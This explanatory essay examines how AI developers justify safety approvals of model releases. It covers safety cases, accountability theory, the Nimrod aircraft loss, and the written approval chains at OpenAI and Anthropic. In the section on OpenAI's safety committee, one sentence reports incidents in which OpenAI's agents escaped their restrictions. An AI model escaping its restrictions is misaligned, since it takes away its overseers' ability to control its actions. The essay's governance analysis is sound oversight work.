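# How AI developers justify their safety approvals of model releases, and to whom

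## What a safety sign-off is and how to tell a reasoned one from a formality

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build general-purpose AI models, which learn patterns from large amounts of data and can write text, produce computer code, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The abilities that make a model useful to a chemist or a network administrator can also help someone make poison or break into a network, so before a developer offers a new model to customers, someone inside the company decides that it is safe enough. This decision, the safety sign-off, can cover a general release or a restricted one, such as access for a few chosen customers. It can also cover internal deployment, which is use of the model within the company that built it.

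At most AI companies, outsiders can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything, according to *Who Can Say No?*, a preprint on the control of advanced AI (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). The reasons a developer gives for its approval therefore matter a great deal, as does who can question them. Some approvals rest on reasons that would have led the developer to refuse if the test results had been different. Others are formalities that follow the procedure but could not have changed the outcome. The two are hard to tell apart from outside because both produce test results, a document and a signature.

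### From the final tests to the release

Practice differs between companies, but events usually follow the order in this invented example. Months before the release, a developer publishes a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when it finds them. For each danger it sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it must add stronger safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that reduces the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring, restricting access or protecting against theft.

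After training ends, testers collect evidence by asking the model expert-level biology questions, having it try to break into simulated computer networks, and trying to persuade it to do things it normally refuses to do. The developer may also invite outside people or organisations to examine the model or the company's safety reasoning.

A safety team then compares the results with the thresholds and writes a recommendation. This takes judgement, because a result may fall just short of a threshold or a test may have ended early. The team may also argue that the model adds little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what already exists, for example because a competitor already sells a model that gives an attacker the same help.

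Depending on the company, an executive, a committee or the board decides whether to approve the release. The developer then publishes the model with a system card (some companies call it a model card), which reports the tests and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes a periodic risk report, which covers the overall risk from its models and its reasons for proceeding. The public usually first reads the reasons for a decision once the model has already been released.

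Test findings lose detail each time someone passes them on. The testers know which runs crashed and which results surprised them. The person approving the release reads a summary, perhaps with a launch date already set, and the public reads an edited version of that summary.

The people who receive the reasons also differ in what they can do about them. Executives can see whatever they ask for and can refuse to approve the release, but they are also responsible for the launch and its revenue. A board relies on what executives show it, but can overrule or dismiss them. Staff often know the evidence best and can object, resign or speak out, though this usually hurts them in some way. Outside assessors see what their agreement with the developer lets them see, and it may also limit what they can publish. A regulator can demand documents and impose penalties as far as the law allows. The public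 can read the system card, and can criticise the company or switch to a competitor.

### Safety cases

Safety cases were designed for decisions of this kind. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in the nuclear, aviation and rail industries have written them for decades. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, manufacturers had mostly shown safety by following fixed design rules, and critics argued that these rules did not make them examine the dangers of their own systems as a whole.

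A safety case has four parts: an objective that defines "safe enough", an argument that the system meets it, evidence for that argument, and a scope that sets out the conditions under which all of this holds. The writer starts by presuming that the system is unsafe and has to show otherwise. A developer can satisfy its framework by showing that a model stays below every threshold, but in a safety case it must also explain why a model below those thresholds is safe enough to release. Buhl and colleagues want the safety case to go from the developer to a reviewer, inside or outside the company, and then to a decision-maker such as the board or a regulator.

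A small invented example shows the form. It adds a line for the finding that would defeat the case.

| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model does not enable a person without hacking skills to shut down a hospital's computer network. |
| Scope | This version of the model, on the company's own servers, with monitoring switched on, for six months. |
| Argument | The attack takes five steps in sequence. The model cannot complete all five without an expert's help, so an unskilled user cannot carry out the attack with it. |
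| Evidence | In 200 attempts on a copy of a hospital network, the model never got past the third step. An outside team spent two weeks trying to get better results from it and failed. |
| Defeating finding | Any run completes all five steps, or the copy turns out to have better defences than real hospitals have. |

The evidence alone does not establish the claim. If 200 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level (the solution to (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰ = 0.05). At that rate, 10,000 attempts by customers would produce about 150 successful attacks. The developer needs a further argument, for example that the model stops at the third step for a reason that repetition does not overcome, or that monitoring would catch a customer who kept trying.

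The gap widens with rarer and larger harms. In a sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. No feasible series of tests can measure a probability that small, so the case has to rely mostly on argument. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound.

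Suppose that two days before the launch, one run completes all five steps. The developer can hold the model back, add a safeguard and write a new case, or declare the run unrepresentative. That last explanation may be correct, since a fault in the test network could have produced the result. But a reader can judge it only if the developer wrote down beforehand what would invalidate the claim.

People disagree about how well safety cases work, even in the industries that use them. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence of their effect, and that critics say safety cases create false assurance because adequate ones are hard to write and review. Most practitioners still think they are effective.

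In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object to the way AI researchers have adapted safety cases. They work in safety assurance, the engineering field where the method originated. In that field, a safety case begins with a system's design and continues until its retirement, whereas most AI versions concentrate on the moment of release. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. For an AI model, those choices would include its training data and training methods. AI researchers justify safety cases by their record in other industries, but Feakins and colleagues argue that this record is no justification if developers use the name without the methods.

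Some AI researchers have doubts about safety cases themselves. Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases have bad effects on how developers reason and would rather see developers collect evidence. They also report that Bowen and colleagues fear testing can stop once a developer has a single compelling case. Feakins and colleagues answer that developers making a proper safety case gather evidence about risks throughout development and keep evaluating a safety-critical system after release. This is a fair defence of the method as its specialists teach it, but it helps less when a company in a hurry chooses its conclusion first and writes the argument afterwards.

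### Answerability, accountability and ceremony

Publishing its reasons does not by itself make a developer accountable. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European government, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a parliament, a court or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

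Scholars disagree about whether the last element, the possibility of consequences, is necessary. Some think that reporting, justification and debate are enough. Bovens insists on it, because without it the actor merely provides information. The forum need not punish anyone, but the actor must know that it could face consequences. Answerability, then, is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone, and accountability is answerability to someone who can judge the explanation and impose consequences. Rosenbacke and colleagues apply the distinction to records of AI decisions, writing that the name on a record "is decoration" if the record can change nothing.

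A system card on a company website meets this standard poorly. Its readers cannot make the company answer questions, and the company chooses the contents where no law prescribes them. Bovens treats such openness as a precondition of accountability, because a forum needs information, but not as accountability itself. The same document comes closer to the standard when it is presented to a board that can question the chief executive and reject the release.

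Consequences can also be indirect. Bovens gives the example of public auditors, who usually cannot enforce their findings but report to a parliament that can put pressure on a minister. An assessor without a veto could hold an AI developer to account in the same way if a board or regulator acts on the findings. Bad publicity is also a consequence. Bovens cites Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner whose public image and career fell apart after allegations of nepotism.

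Accountability in this sense mostly means judging a decision after it is made, although expecting to be judged can make people more careful beforehand. For some releases, judging the decision afterwards is too late, because a developer that lets anyone download a model cannot recall the copies. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over irreversible decisions exists only if someone can prevent them in time, so challenging such a decision beforehand matters as much as judging it later.

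Procedures can fail even where everybody follows them. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, a classic sociology paper, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations keep formal structures that have little influence on their daily work because those structures give them legitimacy. An organisation that adopts the departments, programmes and rules society expects gains support and resources, whether or not the rules improve its output. Applying the rules strictly would often get in the way of the work, so the organisation lets its practice depart from them, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Goals become vague, data on results become hard to find, and inspection becomes a formality.

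Meyer and Rowan expect decoupling most where outsiders find the output hard to judge. A buyer can inspect a car, but nobody can inspect a school leaver's education in the same way, so people look at certificates instead. The safety of a general-purpose model is more like an education than a car, because the worst harms may be rare, delayed and difficult to trace to one release. Decoupling does not require dishonesty, as the people Meyer and Rowan describe act in good faith and assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly. Their examples come largely from schools and hospitals. The theory does not prove that an AI developer's safety committee is ceremonial, but it does mean that the committee's existence is weak evidence of its influence.

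Checking can also become a ritual. Haddon-Cave (2017), the British judge who had investigated a fatal military air accident, complained in his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that audits of safety cases tend to examine the process and neglect the substance. He quoted a former railway inspector, who had told an earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. An auditor of an AI developer could make the same mistake by confirming that the company ran every test in its framework without asking whether those tests would detect the danger.

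### Six tests

These ideas lead to six questions about any release. Each question has its own support in the literature, but no law or standard contains all six.

1. Did the developer fix the decision rule before it saw the results? In established risk management an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage and judges the results against them later, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, explain. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this with medical trials, in which researchers write down the pass mark in advance so that it cannot move to wherever the result landed.

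2. Do the reasons state what would have led to a refusal? Rosenbacke and colleagues hold that anyone who calls a system safe should also state what would show it to be unsafe. Haddon-Cave criticised safety cases that set out to prove a system safe and never asked how it might fail.

3. Did the decider answer a challenge from someone independent of the launch before deciding? For Rosenbacke and colleagues, independent means that the challenger's pay and promotion do not depend on the approval. They warn against a challenge that enters the record only afterwards, which proves that someone listened to dissent and leaves open whether it could have changed anything.

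4. Does the developer name the decider? Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for a person with defined authority, and do not accept a committee or a job title. The purpose is to stop a decision from disappearing into shared responsibility.

5. Can the audience check the evidence? Bovens requires a forum that can question whether the information is adequate. Buhl and colleagues want a safety case to include a detailed account of how the developer produced each piece of evidence.

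6. Has the power to refuse ever changed a release? Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a power to stop that nobody has used or tested as "a claim, not a fact".

Much of the list thus comes from Rosenbacke and colleagues, who proposed a standard for public answers about the control of AI. An answer must contain a named owner, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or has tested under independent observation, "or an honest statement that neither has happened". The date matters for the first question because without it nobody can establish whether the rule came before the results. The number could be the count of decisions that changed after a challenge. The proposal is a preprint from October 2026, and three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind. Rosenbacke and colleagues also concede that the theories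 they cite do not prove that their measures would work.

Some of these questions are easier to satisfy than others. A company can easily print a name, but delaying or restricting a release after an objection costs it money and is harder to stage. The answers also don't measure how dangerous a model is, since a developer can reason well and still be wrong, or approve a model carelessly without causing harm. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want reviewers to judge a decision by what the decider knew and how they dealt with warnings, rather than by the outcome.

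### The Nimrod safety case

One well-documented test of these questions is the loss of Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Investigators could recover little of the wreckage, but concluded that fuel had most probably touched a very hot air duct in the lower fuselage. An independent review led by Charles Haddon-Cave then published its findings on the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The review had no statutory powers, worked in Ministry of Defence premises and borrowed some of the ministry's staff. Pennington nevertheless found, in an essay on the review called *Normalisation of Deviance*, that its conclusions and its naming of individuals left no doubt about its independence.

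Regulations of September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. For the Nimrod's, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases between 2001 and 2005, the ministry's project team carried out the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The executive summary of the review, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, severely criticises their work. It says that BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot duct, was among them. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much remained open.

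The project team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed it off without reading them at all. The project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave added in a later speech that the handover and signature took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. He found that all this reflected a common assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

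The companies responded cautiously to the review. BAE Systems said the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", and QinetiQ promised to learn from the findings, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Uncertainty about what ignited the fuel does not justify the sign-off, because the fire hazard was still recorded as open when the documents were signed two years before the accident.

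The approval does poorly on the six questions, although on paper it had nearly everything that a careful outsider might look for: a legal requirement, a long document and an adviser with the word "independent" in its role. Rules existed in advance, including the project team's own safety management plan, but the team did not follow the plan and classed the remaining hazards on a basis that Haddon-Cave called "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic". It is hard to imagine what finding would have led to a refusal, because people had assumed the answer before the work began. They had reversed the burden of proof, as an AI company would if it approved a new model because the previous one had caused no disaster.

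QinetiQ should have challenged the safety case, but its representatives failed to ask any intelligent questions at the key meetings. The signatories were identifiable, and the review assigned primary responsibility to eight people in the three organisations, but being identifiable had not made them more careful at the time. The engineers and crews at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, had taken no part in the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed. Both the project team and QinetiQ signed with the most dangerous hazard unresolved.

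This verdict is easier to reach in hindsight than it would have been in 2005. The 40 percent figure became public because a review gained access to documents and witnesses after 14 deaths. Someone outside the programme who asked the same six questions before the accident could have received reassuring answers to most of them from people who believed what they were saying. How much the questions reveal depends on how much access the person asking them has. A single failed case also cannot show how often a sound approval would fail the same tests.

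Accountability came three years after the aircraft was lost. In December 2009 the Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, told the House of Commons how the government would carry out the recommendations. UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) lists a new military aviation authority among the changes. There was a forum of the kind Bovens describes, with questions, judgement and consequences.

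Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Outside consultants wrote them at great length, partly to justify their invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. He also recommended an article by the safety engineer Tim Kelly on how safety cases go wrong. One problem is the "apologetic" safety case, whose writer avoids an uncomfortable truth because a redesign would cost too much. Another is that too few people have the skill to challenge a safety case rather than write one.

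Even so, Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable when properly used. He wanted the armed forces to write them in-house, with the crews involved, to keep them short, and to rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence later reviewed the idea of risk cases and rejected it.

### Few refusals, and evidence that cannot be public

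A developer may object that a lack of refusals proves nothing against it. If its engineers find problems early and correct them during training, a model that reaches the final meeting will usually deserve approval, and a company that often refused at that stage would have a problem earlier in development. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept the point. They note that, according to research on organisations that run hazardous technology with few accidents, the number of stops is ambiguous because frequent intervention can mean vigilance or poor control earlier on. A company with a target for refusals could also meet it by proposing releases it never intended to make.

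For this reason, the sixth question covers any change to a release, including refusal. A delay, a smaller group of customers or an extra safeguard would count if it followed an objection and the developer can show what the plan was beforehand. Good control earlier on should also leave evidence, such as a training run that engineers altered after a bad test result. A company with no such example can still rehearse using its power to stop a release, with an outsider watching, or state openly that it has never used that power. Rosenbacke and colleagues would rather read that admission than another description of a process.

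The other objection is that publishing a full account of the requests that get past a model's safeguards would help attackers, and that details of training methods would be commercially useful to competitors. Rosenbacke and colleagues agree that a developer cannot publish everything. They propose telling the public that a record exists, who was responsible for the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened, while an independent supervisor keeps the evidence. The developer would have to give a reason and a time limit for anything it withholds.

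This is why the fifth question refers to an audience, which need not be the public. An outside assessor with full access can check evidence that should not be published. The wording of a dangerous test question may need to stay secret, but the pass mark, the date the company set it and the name of the person who accepted the result seldom do. Confidential review still requires the public to trust the assessor instead of the developer, and they have little reason to do so if the developer chooses the assessor, pays the fee and can end the contract.

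## Who decides: the written approval rules at the main developers

Under the written rules of OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive decides whether to release a model. At OpenAI, an internal group advises the chief executive first, and a committee of the board can intervene. At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the decision with one other member of staff, and the board and a separate trust normally hear of it afterwards.

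Several of the six questions depend on these arrangements. A challenger is not independent if they owe their position to the person they are challenging, and no one can refuse a release unless they have the power to do so.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's main rulebook is its *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from 15 April 2025. It covers "severe harm", meaning an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical knowledge, hacking, and the ability to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches High in biology, for instance, if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards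 before it releases the model. A model at Critical could create a new kind of danger, and it needs safeguards while OpenAI is still developing it.

OpenAI's process begins with automated tests, and the company sets in advance the scores that would indicate a model may have crossed a threshold. Staff send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deeper investigation, such as laboratory studies or work by outside experts. If the model has crossed the threshold, a Safeguards Report lists the ways it could lead to harm, the protection against each, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose better ones.

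The group at OpenAI considers both the scores set in advance and its own "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It has good reason to do this, because an automated test is only a rough substitute for the danger. But this means that OpenAI only partly fixes its decision rule before it sees the results. To know whether the standard changed, an outsider has to learn why the group followed the scores or departed from them.

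The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership makes all final decisions and can accept any remaining risk. It can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can reappoint them. It also chooses the chair, who makes the final decisions within the group.

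The filibuster clause is defensible because without it the advisory group could block a release by failing to meet, which would give it power without responsibility. The appointments are harder to defend. The chief executive, or a designate, chooses the company leaders who sit in the group and can leave them out next year, yet these leaders might have to tell the chief executive to stop. They may well be frank, but Rosenbacke and colleagues would not call them independent of the launch.

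For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results in each category, its reasons for the decision and any other information that was decisive. For models above the High threshold, it also promises to describe the safeguards. It may summarise or redact any of this to protect safety or intellectual property. Employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, but OpenAI makes no such promise to the public. A chief executive who approved a model against the group's advice could therefore publish reasons for the approval without mentioning the advice, unless the company regarded the disagreement as decisive. OpenAI could easily prevent this by publishing the recommendation with the decision.

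### A second rulebook and a promised rewrite

In May 2026 OpenAI added a document for Californian and European law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It covers smaller disasters than the older Preparedness Framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach. The new document does not change the chain of decision, and it refers readers to the older one for details of who decides. For European purposes, the directors of the subsidiary OpenAI Ireland Limited also oversee the risks.

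OpenAI now undertakes to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". A dated list of these conditions would let readers check later whether any had occurred. However, the conditions describe when an approval would lapse, and they may differ from the findings that would have led OpenAI to refuse approval. OpenAI also promises to publish details of its assessments, but does not specifically promise to publish this justification.

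OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first set out there, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The model at issue was Astra, which had come close to the Critical threshold for hacking, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI said the changes were part of a wider tightening of its standards and not a response to one incident alone.

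The April 2025 text made a rewrite almost unavoidable. If a model has Critical hacking ability, the most dangerous level, the text requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but the text doesn't define that standard. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. Engineers can hardly design detailed protection against abilities that nobody has seen, but a company that writes the standard after it has built all or part of a model knows which standard that model would pass.

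The quality of the evidence also depends on people who have no formal role in the decision. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not specify which team prepares the reports that the Safety Advisory Group reads. In August 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained. Whoever is right, a company could break up the team that tests for catastrophic risks without changing its rules on who recommends and who decides.

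### Who can stop OpenAI's chief executive

Two boards sit above the chief executive, one at the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and one at OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls. The company is a public benefit corporation, which means it has a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. This structure dates from October 2025. KPBS (2025) reported that the foundation received a stake of about 26 percent, worth $130 billion, and can appoint the company's directors and intervene on safety through a special committee. That committee is the Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board.

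The Preparedness Framework predates this structure and describes a limited role for the committee, which can see how the process works, review decisions and demand reports from leadership. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course "where necessary".

The restructuring gave the committee a firmer basis. The attorneys general of California and Delaware examined the plan and obtained commitments from OpenAI before they agreed not to object. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that, according to the Delaware attorney general, the committee can "oversee and review" OpenAI's technology development and stop the release of a new product. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had fought the restructuring, counted 20 concessions to the attorneys general. It concluded that the foundation had a right of approval on safety and security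 matters and could stop OpenAI from releasing a model. The campaign had an interest in presenting the concessions as a success, but its account agrees with the Delaware attorney general's on the power to halt a release.

It is less clear whether the committee must agree before each release. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, writes that the committee has the final decision on whether OpenAI releases new models such as Astra. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive makes that decision and the board may reverse it. If a release needs the committee's approval, the launch waits until the committee gives it, but if the committee can only stop a release, the launch goes ahead unless its members learn of the problem and act in time. The undertakings support at least a power to stop releases, and how well that power works depends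 heavily on how early and how fully management informs the committee.

OpenAI also accepted a limit on what its directors may consider. Under a memorandum the company signed with the California Attorney General (2025), its certificate of incorporation must require the directors of the public benefit corporation to consider "only the Mission" on safety and security issues, and not the financial interests of shareholders or any other interest. The rule also covers matters arising from the committee members' actions and decisions. In a review of the agreements almost a year later, Not For Private Gain (2026) still treated the rule as the most important concession.

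The rule is strong in one respect, because a director could not lawfully answer a safety objection by pointing to lost revenue, but its effect in an actual dispute is harder to predict. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most work, benefits all of humanity, and an executive could argue in good faith that an early release serves that aim. Someone also has to decide that a question is about safety, and a launch date is usually a commercial matter too. The memorandum places the duty on the board, whereas the Preparedness Framework leaves the release decision to the chief executive or a designate.

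The committee's independence was the weakest part of the arrangement at the start. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had helped to organise the campaign, pointed out that the two boards were identical except that Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon University professor who chairs the committee, sat only on the foundation's board. This overlap weakened the foundation's right to dismiss the company's directors, because its own directors would have had to dismiss themselves. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. OpenAI did not reply when the news organisation CalMatters asked how it would protect the foundation's independence, according to KPBS.

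Delaware made it a condition that, within a year of the restructuring, the foundation have at least two directors who do not sit on the company's board, including the committee's chair, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI must also give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes in its governance.

In September 2026, a few weeks before that one-year period ended, Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and the committee. *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026) reports that he attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer, which would make him the second such director. Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research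 Center, a nonprofit that works to keep AI systems in line with human interests, and advised the US government's centre for AI standards.

Christiano is an unusual choice for a company that wants an easy approval. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term", and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He described his appointment as neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He brings to the committee an ability to question technical evidence, which Tim Kelly found to be scarce among reviewers of safety cases. However, the Preparedness Framework gives no individual member a veto, so Christiano's influence depends on persuading his colleagues.

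The committee also doesn't explain itself much in public. Сизов reported that, as of September 2026, Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents in which OpenAI's agents had escaped their restrictions, and that OpenAI did not answer a question from the news site TechCrunch about his view of them. In Bovens's terms, the committee is a forum that can judge the chief executive. The two attorneys general, who can hold OpenAI to a written agreement, are the clearest candidates to judge the committee.

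### Anthropic's two deciders

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Under it, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, make "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the resulting development or release plans. They must promptly send their decision, the underlying risk report and colleagues' feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that was set up to protect the company's public purpose and elects some of its directors.

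So the board and the trust normally receive the reasons after the decision has been made. The policy has no sentence like OpenAI's on reversing a decision, although a company's board can usually overrule its chief executive without one. The policy does give the directors more than management's conclusion, including the criticisms that Anthropic's own staff made of the report. But if the model is already on sale, the directors have to weigh any objection against the cost of withdrawing it.

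The Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, makes sure its implementation has enough resources, approves decisions to develop or release models, checks major contracts against the policy, and receives reports of possible breaches. Giving all these duties to one person makes it clear who decides, and means that the decider knows the rules thoroughly. It also means that an employee who thinks a release broke the policy might complain to the person who approved it.

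Anthropic has partly dealt with this problem. Staff can report anonymously and can choose a recipient other than the officer. The alternatives include at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, whether or not they proved correct, and Anthropic must notify it promptly of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. The company also promises to protect anyone who makes a report from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

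The policy does not specify who appoints the officer, who can dismiss them, or what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. Because approving releases is one of the officer's listed duties, the policy seems to require both to agree, so either could refuse. That would give the officer more power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose advice the chief executive can reject or do without. But the veto would mean little if the officer could be dismissed for using it. It would be much more credible if the policy required the board or the trust to consent to the officer's removal.

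The trust's own powers under the policy are mostly powers to get information. Since 29 April 2026, it has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic has needed its approval for the choice of reviewers. It also receives regular briefings. The policy does not ordinarily let it refuse a release, so its influence is indirect, through the directors it elects and what an outside reviewer might publish.

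Anthropic also reports to its employees. At least 200 of them receive each risk report without redactions, and all staff with regular clearance receive a version with very few redactions. Until July 2026, everyone with regular clearance received the full report. Anthropic said it changed this because some of the information is sensitive and the company has grown. Its staff can still see far more than the summary that OpenAI's employees may request, and having 200 readers makes it difficult to keep a seriously misleading report secret.

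About once a year, an outside firm or person checks whether Anthropic followed the main procedures in the policy. The review is designed to cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so, like the audits that Haddon-Cave criticised, it could not show that a release was unsafe if everybody had followed the steps.

The two chains compare as follows.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
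| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group, whose members leadership appoints | Internal experts and staff who comment on the risk report; usually outsiders too |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who can refuse or reverse | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release; the board can reverse a decision | Board and trust must approve if the case rests largely on marginal risk |
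| Who else sees the reasons | Employees, in summary and on request | Board, trust, at least 200 employees in full, other cleared staff with few redactions |
| What the public receives | Test results and reasons for major releases; safeguards above High | Risk reports every three to six months, with each redaction disclosed |
| Who changes the rules | Leadership, on the group's advice | Board, in consultation with the trust |

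### When a competitor's model is the reason

The companies differ most over approvals that rely on marginal risk. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers comparable models from other developers, and their safeguards, whenever it assesses a release. OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protection. To do so, it must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The decision follows the usual route to the chief executive.

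At Anthropic, if marginal risk plays "a major role in a decision to move forward", the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report. This is the only case where the policy requires people outside management to agree before the company proceeds with a model.

Anthropic has put the extra check in a sensible place. An argument from marginal risk is tempting because almost any new model can look harmless next to a competitor's, and the competitor can make the same argument. If every developer accepts it, safeguards can weaken across the industry even though each company has made only a small adjustment. Commercial pressure is also strongest when a competitor already sells something similar. Trustees have less reason to feel that pressure than directors, who share some of it.

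The check has a weak point because it depends on somebody first judging that the argument plays a major role. A report could claim that the risks are low in themselves and mention competitors only in support, and the chief executive and the officer would then decide alone. The board and the trust would see the report afterwards and could dispute the classification. The required approval is also tied to risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, separately from individual releases. The officer, whose duties include interpretation, would have to decide how the rule applies to a model released between two reports.

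### Who can change the rules

A rule for approving releases offers little protection if the person who applies it can change it the week before a release. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, which then follows the standard process. The chief executive or a designate therefore decides on changes to the rules as well as on releases, though the board can reverse those decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

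Anthropic has used this procedure often. Its changelog lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Some changes added checks, such as the trust's new powers in April, while others gave the company more freedom. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require an argument that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. It said this was more practical than having the board approve tests beforehand, because its most accurate tests changed so often. That may be true, but the change removed a chance for people outside management to agree to a pass mark before the results were known.

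Whether outsiders can follow such changes depends on when developers publish them. Anthropic commits to publishing a new version of its policy, with a record of the differences, on or before the day it takes effect. OpenAI presents material updates to its Frontier Governance Framework to the Safety and Security Committee, and allows itself up to 30 days after an update to publish the changes and the reasons for them. In principle, it could therefore release a model under an amended rule several weeks before the public could read the amendment.

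### Good rules and actual refusals

Grading safety frameworks by their text can establish useful facts, for example that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has no veto and that Anthropic's trust cannot refuse an ordinary release. A vague or missing rule is also a fair reason for a low grade, since nobody can hold a company to a commitment it has not made.

A high grade is harder to interpret. Two developers could adopt the same text and receive the same score, even though the chief executive of one might follow every warning while advisers at the other learn not to issue any. Meyer and Rowan's work on decoupling suggests that this difference could last for years. A low grade can also mislead, if a company with thin written rules has a cautious chief executive who listens to the engineers.

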